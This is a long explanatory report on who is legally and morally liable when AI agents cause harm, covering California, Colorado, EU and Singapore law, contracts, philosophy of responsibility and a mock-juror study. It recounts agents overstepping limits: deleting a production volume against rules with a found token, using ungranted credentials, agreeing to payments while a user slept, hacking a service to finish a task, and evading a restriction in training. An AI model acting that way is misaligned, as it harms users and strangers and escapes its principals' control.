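Since 1 January 2026, defendants sued in California over harm from AI cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, enacted through AB 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, including the lab, the scaffold builder, the deployer and the user. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

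If a car rental firm sued Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in California over the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere could not use the defence that Claude had acted on its own. It could still argue that Railway should have delayed the deletion, or that nobody would have expected an agent to take a token from an unrelated file. The second argument resembles the forbidden defence, but evidence that Anysphere should have known of the risk can defeat it, whereas the forbidden defence would have worked however much Anysphere knew. Anthropic had already warned that the model sometimes used credentials nobody had given it, so a court could find that Anysphere should have known.

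That defence was never strong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had used the defence successfully and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but the enacted law expressly allows all three. Victims still have to prove every part of their claim, so someone who cannot tell whether the model or the scaffold failed is no better off.

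AB 316 may matter more when a jury divides fault by percentage. A defendant presumably cannot ask the jury to assign any fault to the agent, so people and companies would have to bear all of it. But the defendant can still ask the jury to assign a larger share to the user.

### Federal officials and "rogue" agents

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson sees human-sounding descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Ferguson added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the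 audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

This fits some of the documented cases poorly. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a volume, and Crane's rules forbade destructive commands. Brinsa more usefully distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access. The agent broke its instructions, but people had created the token and left it where the agent could find it.

Comparing an agent to a tool also doesn't settle which person to blame. Taken literally, the comparison implies that the blame belongs to whoever gave the instruction, often the user. Sebastian Heyneman told his agent to get him a speaking slot in Davos, but Shortwave's software let it agree to a price while he slept.

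An earlier case suggests how Ferguson might treat the companies. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after he had become chairman. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the complaint did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, or that it had reason to know its users would break the law. On that reasoning, a company's responsibility depends heavily on what it knew, which would count against a lab that had documented its model's dangerous behavior. But as Brinsa points out, Ferguson's remarks are not law, and no court has adopted them.

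The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that liability for the creators of AI is the best guarantee of safety, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system nobody meant it to enter. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This concern applies more to hacking law than to negligence, since a victim can sue over careless testing without showing that anybody intended the attack.

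Two proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The other, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make them liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither was law when Stanciuc described them in October 2026.

### Colorado divides fault, but only for discrimination

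The Colorado General Assembly went further in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The rule covers only discrimination claims in which an automated system materially influenced a decision about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. It does not cover a deleted database, a leaked tax file or an unwanted conference sponsorship.

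Under this rule, a developer, such as an agent's builder, is liable only when the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants, and the agent unlawfully favours younger ones. If the builder sold the agent for hiring, a court would divide the fault between the builder and the employer. If the builder sold it only for scheduling meetings and the employer chose to use it for hiring, the builder would owe nothing under the rule.

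That test is narrower than foreseeability. A builder might know that customers use its scheduling agent for hiring, even though its documents and contracts never mention hiring. Under the new rule, the builder's liability can depend on how it describes its own product. Ordinary product liability, by contrast, can hold a maker responsible for foreseeable misuse, and Colorado leaves any separate liability of that kind in place.

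The law is even harder to apply to a lab that sells a general-purpose model. It does not count a company as a developer if someone else built the company's component into a hiring system without the company's actual knowledge. It also does not cover a conversational system if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. These exceptions protect labs that cannot see how customers use their models, but they also give labs a reason not to monitor that use.

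Colorado stops companies from using contracts to undo the division of fault. A powerful developer could make an employer sign an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's liability, and so have the employer pay the developer's share of any judgment. The law voids such a promise if it covers the indemnified party's own acts or omissions in a discrimination case. A developer can still rely on an indemnity if the customer used the system for something the developer never intended, provided the developer supplied the required documentation. That documentation must describe the system's intended uses, known limitations and instructions for human review, which makes it harder for the employer to claim it didn't know about them.

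The new law gives applicants no new right to sue, so they have to bring claims under existing discrimination law. It also doesn't create joint and several liability. Unless existing law does, an applicant could be unable to collect a bankrupt builder's share of the damages.

### Which losses does the EU's new law cover?

The EU's new product liability law covers many more kinds of product than Colorado's law, but it excludes most business losses. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make companies strictly liable for defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024).

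The directive treats software as a product, even when the customer uses it through the cloud. American courts are still arguing over that question. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. That could protect the maker of a free scaffold such as OpenClaw, but not a company that built the scaffold into a paid product.

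The scaffold builder would normally be the manufacturer of the finished agent, and the lab the manufacturer of a component. Both are liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. This is simpler for the victim than the American component-parts rule, which led to a dispute over how involved Google had been in Character A.I.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be such a modification. A company that retrained a lab's model to ask fewer questions and then sold it could therefore be liable for the dangers it added. A user who only switched off approval prompts would almost certainly not count as a manufacturer, because the builder supplied that option and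 the user isn't selling anything.

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Whichever of them pays can seek contributions from the others, with one exception. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, a micro or small company that makes a software component can agree with the final manufacturer to restrict this right. That would help a small company that makes a plug-in, but not a large lab.

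A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the award either. If an attacker exploited a defect in an email assistant, the builder would owe the victim the full amount even though the attacker was the main wrongdoer. The victim's carelessness can still reduce the award.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume one if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If an agent erased a folder it was asked to rename, the victim might not have to work out whether the model or the file tool had failed.

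A company can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be difficult to use for prompt injection, which researchers have described for years. The directive also forbids contracts, including terms of service, from excluding or limiting this liability towards the victim.

PocketOS could not claim under the directive even if everything had happened in Europe after the new rules began, because only natural persons (people, not companies) can do so. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a self-employed programmer who lost a client database could not recover that loss either. The table applies these limits to several of the earlier cases, assuming that the new rules covered the product.

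| Loss | Could the victim claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | No | The victim is a company and the data were for business |
| William Baude's teaching notes | Probably not | He used the notes for his profession |
| Heyneman's Davos expenses | No | The loss was purely financial |
| The accountant's client's tax file | Not for the leak alone | A leak does not destroy or corrupt the data, though privacy law may apply |
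| A family's photographs, erased by an agent | Yes, if the agent was defective | The data were private |

The rule for physical property is more generous because it excludes only property used solely for work. If a defective agent ruined a laptop that its owner used both at home and at work, the owner could claim for the laptop but not for the work files on it.

European lawmakers could reasonably expect large businesses to bargain over their losses and insure against them. A company of PocketOS's size has little chance of negotiating terms with a cloud host. Its bargaining power is closer to a consumer's, but it gets neither the strict liability nor the help with proof that consumers get.

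### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

Strict liability would matter most if every company and user had taken reasonable care and the agent still caused harm. A working group of more than 20 Singaporean lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives considered such a case in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

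In the paper's invented example, Alice asks a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The agent needs her details from a document, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent recognises in its written reasoning that hacking the service is a high-impact action, but does it anyway because Alice is asleep and the class might fill up. The hack causes further disruption and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people become victims of identity theft.

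The group examined what each party controlled. The lab could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably and disclosed any remaining weaknesses. The builder could have tested for illegal behaviour and provided approval features. The company that supplied the browser tool was less connected to the harm, because its software had correctly carried out the model's clicks. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had already added a safeguard, and constant monitoring would have defeated much of the purpose of having an assistant.

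Singapore's courts generally require the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it came about. In the paper's example, a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it could expect a trading agent to cause financial losses. Some members went further and argued that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so everyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. According to the paper, though, foreseeability remains a problem unless someone defines the type of harm more precisely.

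In Alice's case, the group thought a court might see the hack as an abnormal escalation from an assistant's daily work. That was easier to argue in May 2026, when the paper appeared, than it is now. By the end of August, the public knew about the Australian gym booking and the attack on Hugging Face. A builder that releases a similar assistant today has much more reason to expect that the assistant may break into a system that blocks its goal.

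A claim could still fail even if the harm was foreseeable. Singapore's law also requires a close enough relationship between the defendant and the victim, and the group was unsure whether a builder owes a duty to every stranger its agent might harm. If no one owed a duty, or everyone had been reasonably careful, the cloud company and the people whose data leaked would bear their own losses.

The group considered making a defined set of companies strictly liable. One company would pay the victim first, then recover contributions from the others. That would spare the victim a long technical dispute, but somebody would have to choose which company paid first. Some members worried that strict liability would treat careful companies the same as careless ones and make users less careful. Others replied that even careful companies release agents they know are unpredictable. The group also discussed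 limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or capping the amount owed. It made no specific recommendation. Its members included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, although the paper does not represent their employers' positions.

Most members thought Singapore's existing law could deal with many agent cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a similar view of English law in a statement that does not bind courts. Both bodies expect judges to adapt old rules as cases arrive. This avoids writing detailed rules for technology that may soon change, but it leaves early victims to pay for the lawsuits that clarify the law.

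### What terms of service can shift

Companies can divide losses in advance by contract instead of waiting for those lawsuits. A builder's terms might make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. The lab's terms might make the builder responsible in the same way, and the host's terms might make the customer responsible for backups. The IMDA group worried that if every company in the chain disclaimed responsibility, the user would bear nearly all the risk. A general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly does little to help a user avoid a particular loss.

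Contracts divide losses mainly through liability caps and indemnities. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over a set period. An indemnity requires one party to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other. In its 2025 commercial terms, for example, Anthropic capped its liability at the fees a customer had paid in the previous twelve months. It also promised to defend customers against claims that the model's output infringed someone's intellectual property, but that promise would not help a customer whose agent had deleted somebody's files.

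A contract's cap on liability can affect what a user recovers more than the jury's division of fault does. In the earlier example of a $100,000 loss, the builder was 40% at fault and owed the user $40,000. If the user paid the builder $200 a month and the terms capped liability at a year's fees, the user would recover only $2,400 from the builder. If the lab's contract is only with the builder, the lab's cap does not automatically bind the user, but builders' terms often protect their suppliers as well. Many American states refuse to apply a cap to gross negligence, and Singapore restricts some disclaimers by statute.

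PocketOS's contracts with Cursor and Railway could therefore decide how much money it recovers, whatever a court thought of the two companies' conduct. But the contracts would not make Railway's decision to erase volumes immediately any more reasonable.

### Why a contract does not bind a stranger

A contract ordinarily binds only the parties who made it, a rule lawyers call privity. Even if Alice accepted terms that made her responsible for the agent's actions, the people whose documents leaked, who never agreed to those terms, could still sue the builder in tort, and a cap in Alice's contract would not reduce their claim. If someone outside the contract had suffered the $100,000 loss, the builder would still owe its full $40,000 share.

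The builder might then use an indemnity to recover that money from Alice. This can change who finally pays, but it does not take away the stranger's claim. Few individuals could cover the cost of a serious data breach, and if the user can't pay, the builder would bear the loss despite the indemnity.

Privity can also disadvantage strangers, who usually cannot enforce promises in a contract they did not sign. If a lab promised a builder that its model would always ask before deleting files, a third party harmed by a deletion could not normally sue for breach of that promise. The promise might help show that the lab knew of the danger, but the victim would still need a claim in tort or under a statute.

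Insurance can make such a claim worth bringing when the company at fault is small, but ordinary business policies may not cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A startup with such an exclusion in its policy might lose in court and be unable to pay. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a specialist policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs badly.

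Colorado's ban on certain indemnities still lets companies buy insurance. The distinction is sensible because an indemnity lets a powerful company push its own share of liability onto a weaker customer, while an insurer agrees to take on the risk for a premium. An insurer also has a reason to ask whether an agent can delete live data and whether anyone keeps a separate backup, questions that would have helped PocketOS before April.

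## Can blame be shared when no single party is fully at fault?

Contracts and strict liability can make a company pay for harm it took reasonable care to avoid, but having to pay doesn't mean the company deserves criticism. When several parties each made a small mistake, or no mistake at all, it may seem that nobody deserves the blame for a serious loss. Philosophers disagree about how often this really happens.

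### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) pointed out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People tend to respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask whether each official helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

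In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse, often made by officials, that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. Everyone in the organisation could say the same, so accepting the excuse from one person would mean accepting it from all of them. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been enough to produce the outcome. OpenClaw's creator came close to making this excuse when he said that any scaffold could have done what his did to the Australian gym's booking system.

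It also helps to describe the harm precisely. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental damage" from an oil spill, but somebody decided to skip the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, it is easier to find out who let Railway's API erase volumes immediately than who caused all the trouble at PocketOS. Thompson concedes that even with this method, investigators may identify everyone who made a mistake before a disaster and still find that the damage is out of proportion to anything those people did.

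The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the belief that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the freedom of companies to own software without accepting liability for it. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a trained model makes the problem worse because it merges the work of all its contributors into a single object. In most institutions, several people handle an important decision and can catch each other's mistakes, but a flaw in a model's training reaches every copy at once.

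In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart gave the problem of many hands a strict definition. It occurs when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but "none of the individuals can reasonably be held morally responsible" for it, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. A failure with many contributors does not meet this definition if even one of them deserves blame for the outcome.

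Most of the agent failures described so far do not meet that definition. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility must sometimes fall short. They later distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the PocketOS case is fragmented, because Railway is responsible for the permanent deletion and PocketOS for its missing backup, but neither is to blame for everything that happened.

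### When the obstacle is the machine

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem he called the responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns and changes its own behaviour, nobody can predict or control it well enough to deserve blame for what it does.

His argument doesn't depend on how many people are involved. A programmer who trained a model, built its scaffold and ran it alone could still be surprised by it. And if ten companies contributed to an ordinary payroll program that doesn't learn, people harmed by an error would still struggle to work out who caused it. Reed and colleagues also treat the two obstacles separately. An AI system's autonomy makes it harder for people to foresee and control what it does, while a long supply chain divides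 the remaining knowledge and control among many parties.

Matthias's argument is weaker for today's agents than it first appears. Anthropic's warning about how its model used credentials made the PocketOS deletion foreseeable in general, though not in detail. Thompson similarly argues that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. However, Reed and colleagues think it may become increasingly unworkable to hold organisations responsible on the basis that people can foresee and control an agent's risks.

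Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denied in 2021 that there is a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can adapt to new technology. They can demand an explanation, object to what happened and insist on changes, even if they cannot show that someone had full control over the machine. His account fits the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face, when officials questioned OpenAI and demanded changes although nobody had ordered the attack. But it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who was asking whether anyone deserves blame, because people can demand answers from a company that turns out not to deserve blame.

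Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps, and that learning machines are only one of their causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Every party took reasonable care and the agent still destroyed data |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain to those affected why it happened | Crane asks why the agent deleted the volume and gets only a reconstruction |
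| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A benefits office cannot say why its agent rejected a claim |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able to carry them out | OpenAI's incident leaders apparently did not know about the agents' message board |

This division is useful because closing one gap may leave the others open. If Railway had paid PocketOS in full, Crane would still not know why the agent searched for a token.

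### Measuring each party's responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to put numbers on these judgments. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have had to change their votes before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is only 1/6. In general, a cause has a degree of responsibility of

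1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose an agent erases a database. The builder had left out a confirmation step, the host had made deletions permanent, and the user had given the agent a credential with too much access. Any one of the three missing precautions would have saved the data, so the loss already depends on each omission. Therefore k is 0, and each omission scores 1.

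Now suppose two agents from different builders are working on the same project and send commands to delete the same folder at the same moment. Either command alone would have deleted it. The loss would depend on one command if the other had not been sent. That is one change, so k is 1 and each command scores 1/2.

The result changes if one command arrives a few milliseconds earlier. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Only Suzy's throw is a cause of the broken bottle, so Billy scores 0. The builder of the slower agent would also score 0, even though both builders were equally careless.

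Chockler and Halpern's second measure, blame, corrects for this kind of luck. It is the expected value of a party's responsibility, given what that party believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks every rifle equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if neither builder could know whose command would arrive first, and the chances were even, their blame would be equal.

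The calculation can also allow for what a party ought to have known. Imagine a builder that leaves out a confirmation step because it thinks there is a 50% chance that the host keeps deleted data. If the host does keep the data, there is no loss and the builder's responsibility is 0. If the host doesn't, the builder's responsibility is 1. The builder's blame is therefore

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

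A builder that was certain the host kept everything would bear no blame if judged by its own beliefs. But if the host's documentation plainly stated that deletions were permanent, and the builder should have read it, its degree of blame should be 1. Chockler and Halpern compare this to a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing of a side effect described in the medical literature.

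These numbers look more exact than they are. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which matter a great deal in moral judgment. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "admittedly a naive definition". He also stresses that the answer depends on which facts go into the model of what happened. PocketOS has a large part in its own loss if the model includes the missing backup, but not if the model stops at the delete command. Halpern considers this an advantage because it shows people what they actually disagree about.

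### Why moral shares need not add up to 100%

In the case of the three missing precautions, the scores add up to 3. They can't be used directly to divide damages, because a victim who lost $100,000 should not collect $300,000. Dividing a fixed sum requires a method in which a larger share for one party means a smaller share for someone else.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) divides blame using a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The parties join a hypothetical group one at a time, and each may add to the group's ability to prevent the harm. A party's share of the blame, called its Shapley value, is the average of what it adds across every possible joining order.

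In the case of the three missing precautions, any party could have prevented the loss alone, so the first to join adds everything and the others add nothing. Each party comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the blame. In the case of the two simultaneous commands, neither builder could have saved the folder alone, so the second to join adds everything. Each builder comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

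Two further cases show how the methods differ. *Being implicated*, an essay on guilt and indignation, describes three passers-by who separately ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam. Any two of them could have lifted it, but none could have done so alone, and the man dies. The other case applies an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) to an agent. The builder left out a confirmation prompt, and neither the user nor a supervisor was watching when the agent made a deletion. The prompt would have prevented the deletion if either of them had been watching.

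| Case | Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Three missing precautions, any one of which would have been enough | 1 each, total 3 | 1/3 each |
| Two delete commands, either of which was enough | 1/2 each, total 1 | 1/2 each |
| Three passers-by, any two of whom could have saved the man | 1/2 each, total 1.5 | 1/3 each |
| A missing prompt and two inattentive people | 1/2 each, total 1.5 | 2/3 for the builder, 1/6 for each person |

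(The Shapley values assume that prevention would have cost nothing and would certainly have worked.)

In the last case, the Shapley value seems closer to the truth. Every way of preventing the deletion depended on the builder's prompt, but required only the user or the supervisor, not both. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* criticises Chockler and Halpern's measure for ignoring this kind of difference.

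For the passers-by, however, the Shapley value of each of the first three would fall from 1/3 to 1/4 if a fourth person had also walked past. They would still have left a man to die, and their conduct would be no better because someone else did the same. Likewise, if a lab, a builder and a host each left out an obvious precaution, discovering that a fourth company had also been careless would be a good reason to reduce what each of the three owes, but it wouldn't make their conduct any better.

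Friedenberg and Halpern do allow the total to vary. They reduce a group's blame if preventing the harm would have been expensive. In their formula, the blame for not taking a precaution is the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by

(N − c)/N

where c is the extra cost of the precaution and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost counts as an excuse.

In the earlier example of a file-managing agent, the user could remove 90% of the risk for $50, the builder 80% for $5 and the lab 30% for $1. If a loss was certain unless someone acted, and N is $200, the best plan for the whole group was for the builder and the lab to act, which would have removed 86% of the risk for $6. The group's blame is therefore 0.86 × 194/200, or about 0.83. The Shapley value divides this into 0.41 for the builder, 0.29 for the user and 0.13 for the lab.

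The user's share is surprisingly large, given that the best plan required nothing of the user. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the parties could join, including those in which the user joins before the builder, when narrowing the credential would still have been worthwhile. It can therefore charge a party who was not careless. This makes it a poor way to decide who was at fault, though it is a reasonable way to split a bill among parties already found to be at fault.

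Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame always divides among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients, not a fixed contribution from each. Cooper may be right about morality, but a judge still has to divide the damages. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, observes that one official can be more responsible than another without this implying anything about their shares of compensation, as it would "in the law". When a jury puts a lab's fault at 10%, it decides how much of the loss the lab should pay, but the lab may still be fully to blame for its own careless decision.

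### When everyone met ordinary standards

None of these methods helps much if nobody was careless. Suppose a charity's employee asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent moves donor records into a folder called "Archive". The builder requires approval for deletions but not for moves, because users can easily reverse a move. Years earlier, to comply with privacy rules, the charity had set the drive to erase anything in "Archive" after 60 days. The charity keeps daily backups for a month. Nobody needs the records until the annual appeal five months later, and by then both the records and their backups are gone.

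The loss depended on the move, the erasure rule and how long the backups were kept, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But the lab and the builder did not know about the rule, the employee had either forgotten it or never heard of it, and whoever set it had no reason to expect an agent. Given what each party could reasonably have believed, everyone's blame is close to 0. Philosophers and engineers have suggested three ways to deal with such a case.

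Holding the group responsible could mean either that each member bears some responsibility or that the group itself does, as *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out. The group itself can plausibly be held responsible when it is a company, with managers and a way of making decisions. The lab, the builder, the storage host and the charity are not that kind of group, because they share no aim and some of them have never dealt with one another. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of the members who individually failed to do their part. On that view, the group in the charity's case bears no responsibility, because no member failed to do its part.

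Van de Poel and his co-authors are more willing to blame a loose collection of people if one could reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to prevent harm. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate when that expectation is fair with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish anyway, so his own choice hardly matters and his individual blame is close to 0. The fishermen as a group are still clearly to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but much less so if they had no common language.

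Software companies could agree that storage services should tell agents about automatic erasure rules, but they have little reason to discuss this until someone has noticed the danger. Blaming the group therefore does little to help the charity after the first such loss, though it would be fairer after the fifth. Thompson also warns that blaming only the group treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. A compensation fund paid for by the industry could help the charity without blaming anyone, but it would be a form of insurance.

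Singhal objects to the common statement that a model has "gone rogue", because it hides the people who shaped the model's behaviour. They include whoever produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles or set its safeguard thresholds. In Singhal's view this is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because blame that belongs to people falls on the machine. Singhal wants incident reports to identify who made the decisions, and would hold each person or institution to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

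In the charity's case, tracing might uncover a cause that an ordinary investigation would miss. Perhaps the people who ranked the model's answers were told to treat moving a file as harmless, so the model learned never to ask about it. The lab could correct that for every customer. Tracing would also identify many more people who contributed to the failure, but Singhal's own test would excuse most of them, because someone who ranked answers two years earlier didn't know about the charity's drive and had no authority over it.

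Singhal also accepts that training transforms the judgments that go into it and sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated. This is very close to the gap Matthias described, so tracing cannot always close that gap. Tracing works better for a failure like OpenAI's, where somebody had designed the training task that rewarded an agent for getting around a restriction.

Singhal also proposes that a developer that keeps its training practices secret be held responsible for every reported effect of its model unless it can show that the model did not cause the harm. This would affect the charity more directly, because it might recover its loss from a secretive lab. But the lab would be paying because it was secretive, even though disclosing its training practices would not have revealed the erasure rule.

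**Assigning duties in advance.** Thompson proposes making specific people responsible for preventing future failures, in addition to looking for those who caused past ones. These overseers would monitor how an organisation works and make or recommend changes when they find a weakness. If they neglected that job, it would be clear whom to blame, even for a disaster with many contributors. Thompson acknowledges the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

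Halpern's work on causation helps explain why this can succeed. In one example, a patient named Billy stays ill because none of a hospital's 100 doctors treated him. Any of them could have helped, but only one was assigned to Billy, so it is natural to regard that doctor's omission as the cause. Without an assignment, there would be 100 equal omissions and no obvious person to blame.

If the charity's contract had required the builder to check how its agent's actions would interact with the drive's settings, and the builder had not done so, the builder would be at fault. But if the builder had checked carefully and missed an obscure rule, the loss would still be nobody's fault. Assigning this kind of duty therefore reduces the number of losses that are nobody's fault, but cannot eliminate them.

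This solution is much easier to apply inside one company than across several. OpenAI's managers can decide who has to stop a dangerous test, but no one has authority over a lab, a builder, a host and a charity together. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same difficulty about automated cars, which often come from networks of firms with no clear hierarchy. Contracts or a statute would have to take the place of a manager. Thompson also wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but these aims conflict. The builder knows the agent best but has a commercial interest in giving a reassuring answer, while an outside inspector may know little about how it works.

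Even so, this is the most promising of the three solutions, provided that someone first finds out which duties were missing. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to name individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so reformers could not tell which job to redesign. An account of the charity's loss that mentioned only "a configuration problem" would have the same fault. A useful account would explain that the builder could not see the erasure rule and that nobody had the job of telling the builder about it. The charity, the host and the builder could then assign that job, so that someone would be to blame if it went undone and another folder disappeared.

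## How do ordinary people divide the blame?

When an American negligence claim goes to trial, a jury usually decides what percentage of the fault each party bears. Jurors rarely have training in law or software, so a claim over an AI agent may depend on how ordinary people think about blame. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment in which mock jurors divided the fault for losses involving generative AI.

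### The Path Model of Blame

The experiment draws on the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory that Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe proposed in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In this model, people who see a harm first ask whether a person or group caused it, and then whether that party acted intentionally. If so, they consider whether the party's reasons justified the act. If not, they ask whether the party should have prevented the harm (obligation) and could have (capacity).

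Obligation and capacity together come close to preventability. Capacity also covers much of control, because a party that could have stopped the harm had some power over it. Foreseeability is not a separate step, but in Nguyen and colleagues' version a prior warning can create an obligation. Their participants also learned that an act counts as fault only if reasonable observers could have foreseen that kind of harm. Lior favours this general sort of foreseeability.

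The researchers turned the model into a ranking. A party that did not cause the harm ranks at 0, and one that caused it intentionally ranks at 4. A party that caused it by accident ranks at 1, plus a point if it should have prevented the harm and another if it could have.

### The mock-juror experiment

The 199 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each judged two of four invented cases, and every case involved a $100,000 loss. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease fell ill after following an AI's diet plan and also fasting on a friend's advice. In a third, an unpublished novel leaked after an editor uploaded it to an AI system.

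The fourth case resembles the PocketOS deletion. The owners of an electronics store and a restaurant share a server, which the store owner has promised to manage. He ignores two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds the store's data. The agent finds the server full and deletes old orders, most of them the store's, without asking.

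The study calls the AI company the "deployer", but in each case the company developed the system and offered it to users, so it was both the lab and the scaffold builder. The table shows how the researchers intended participants to see the parties.

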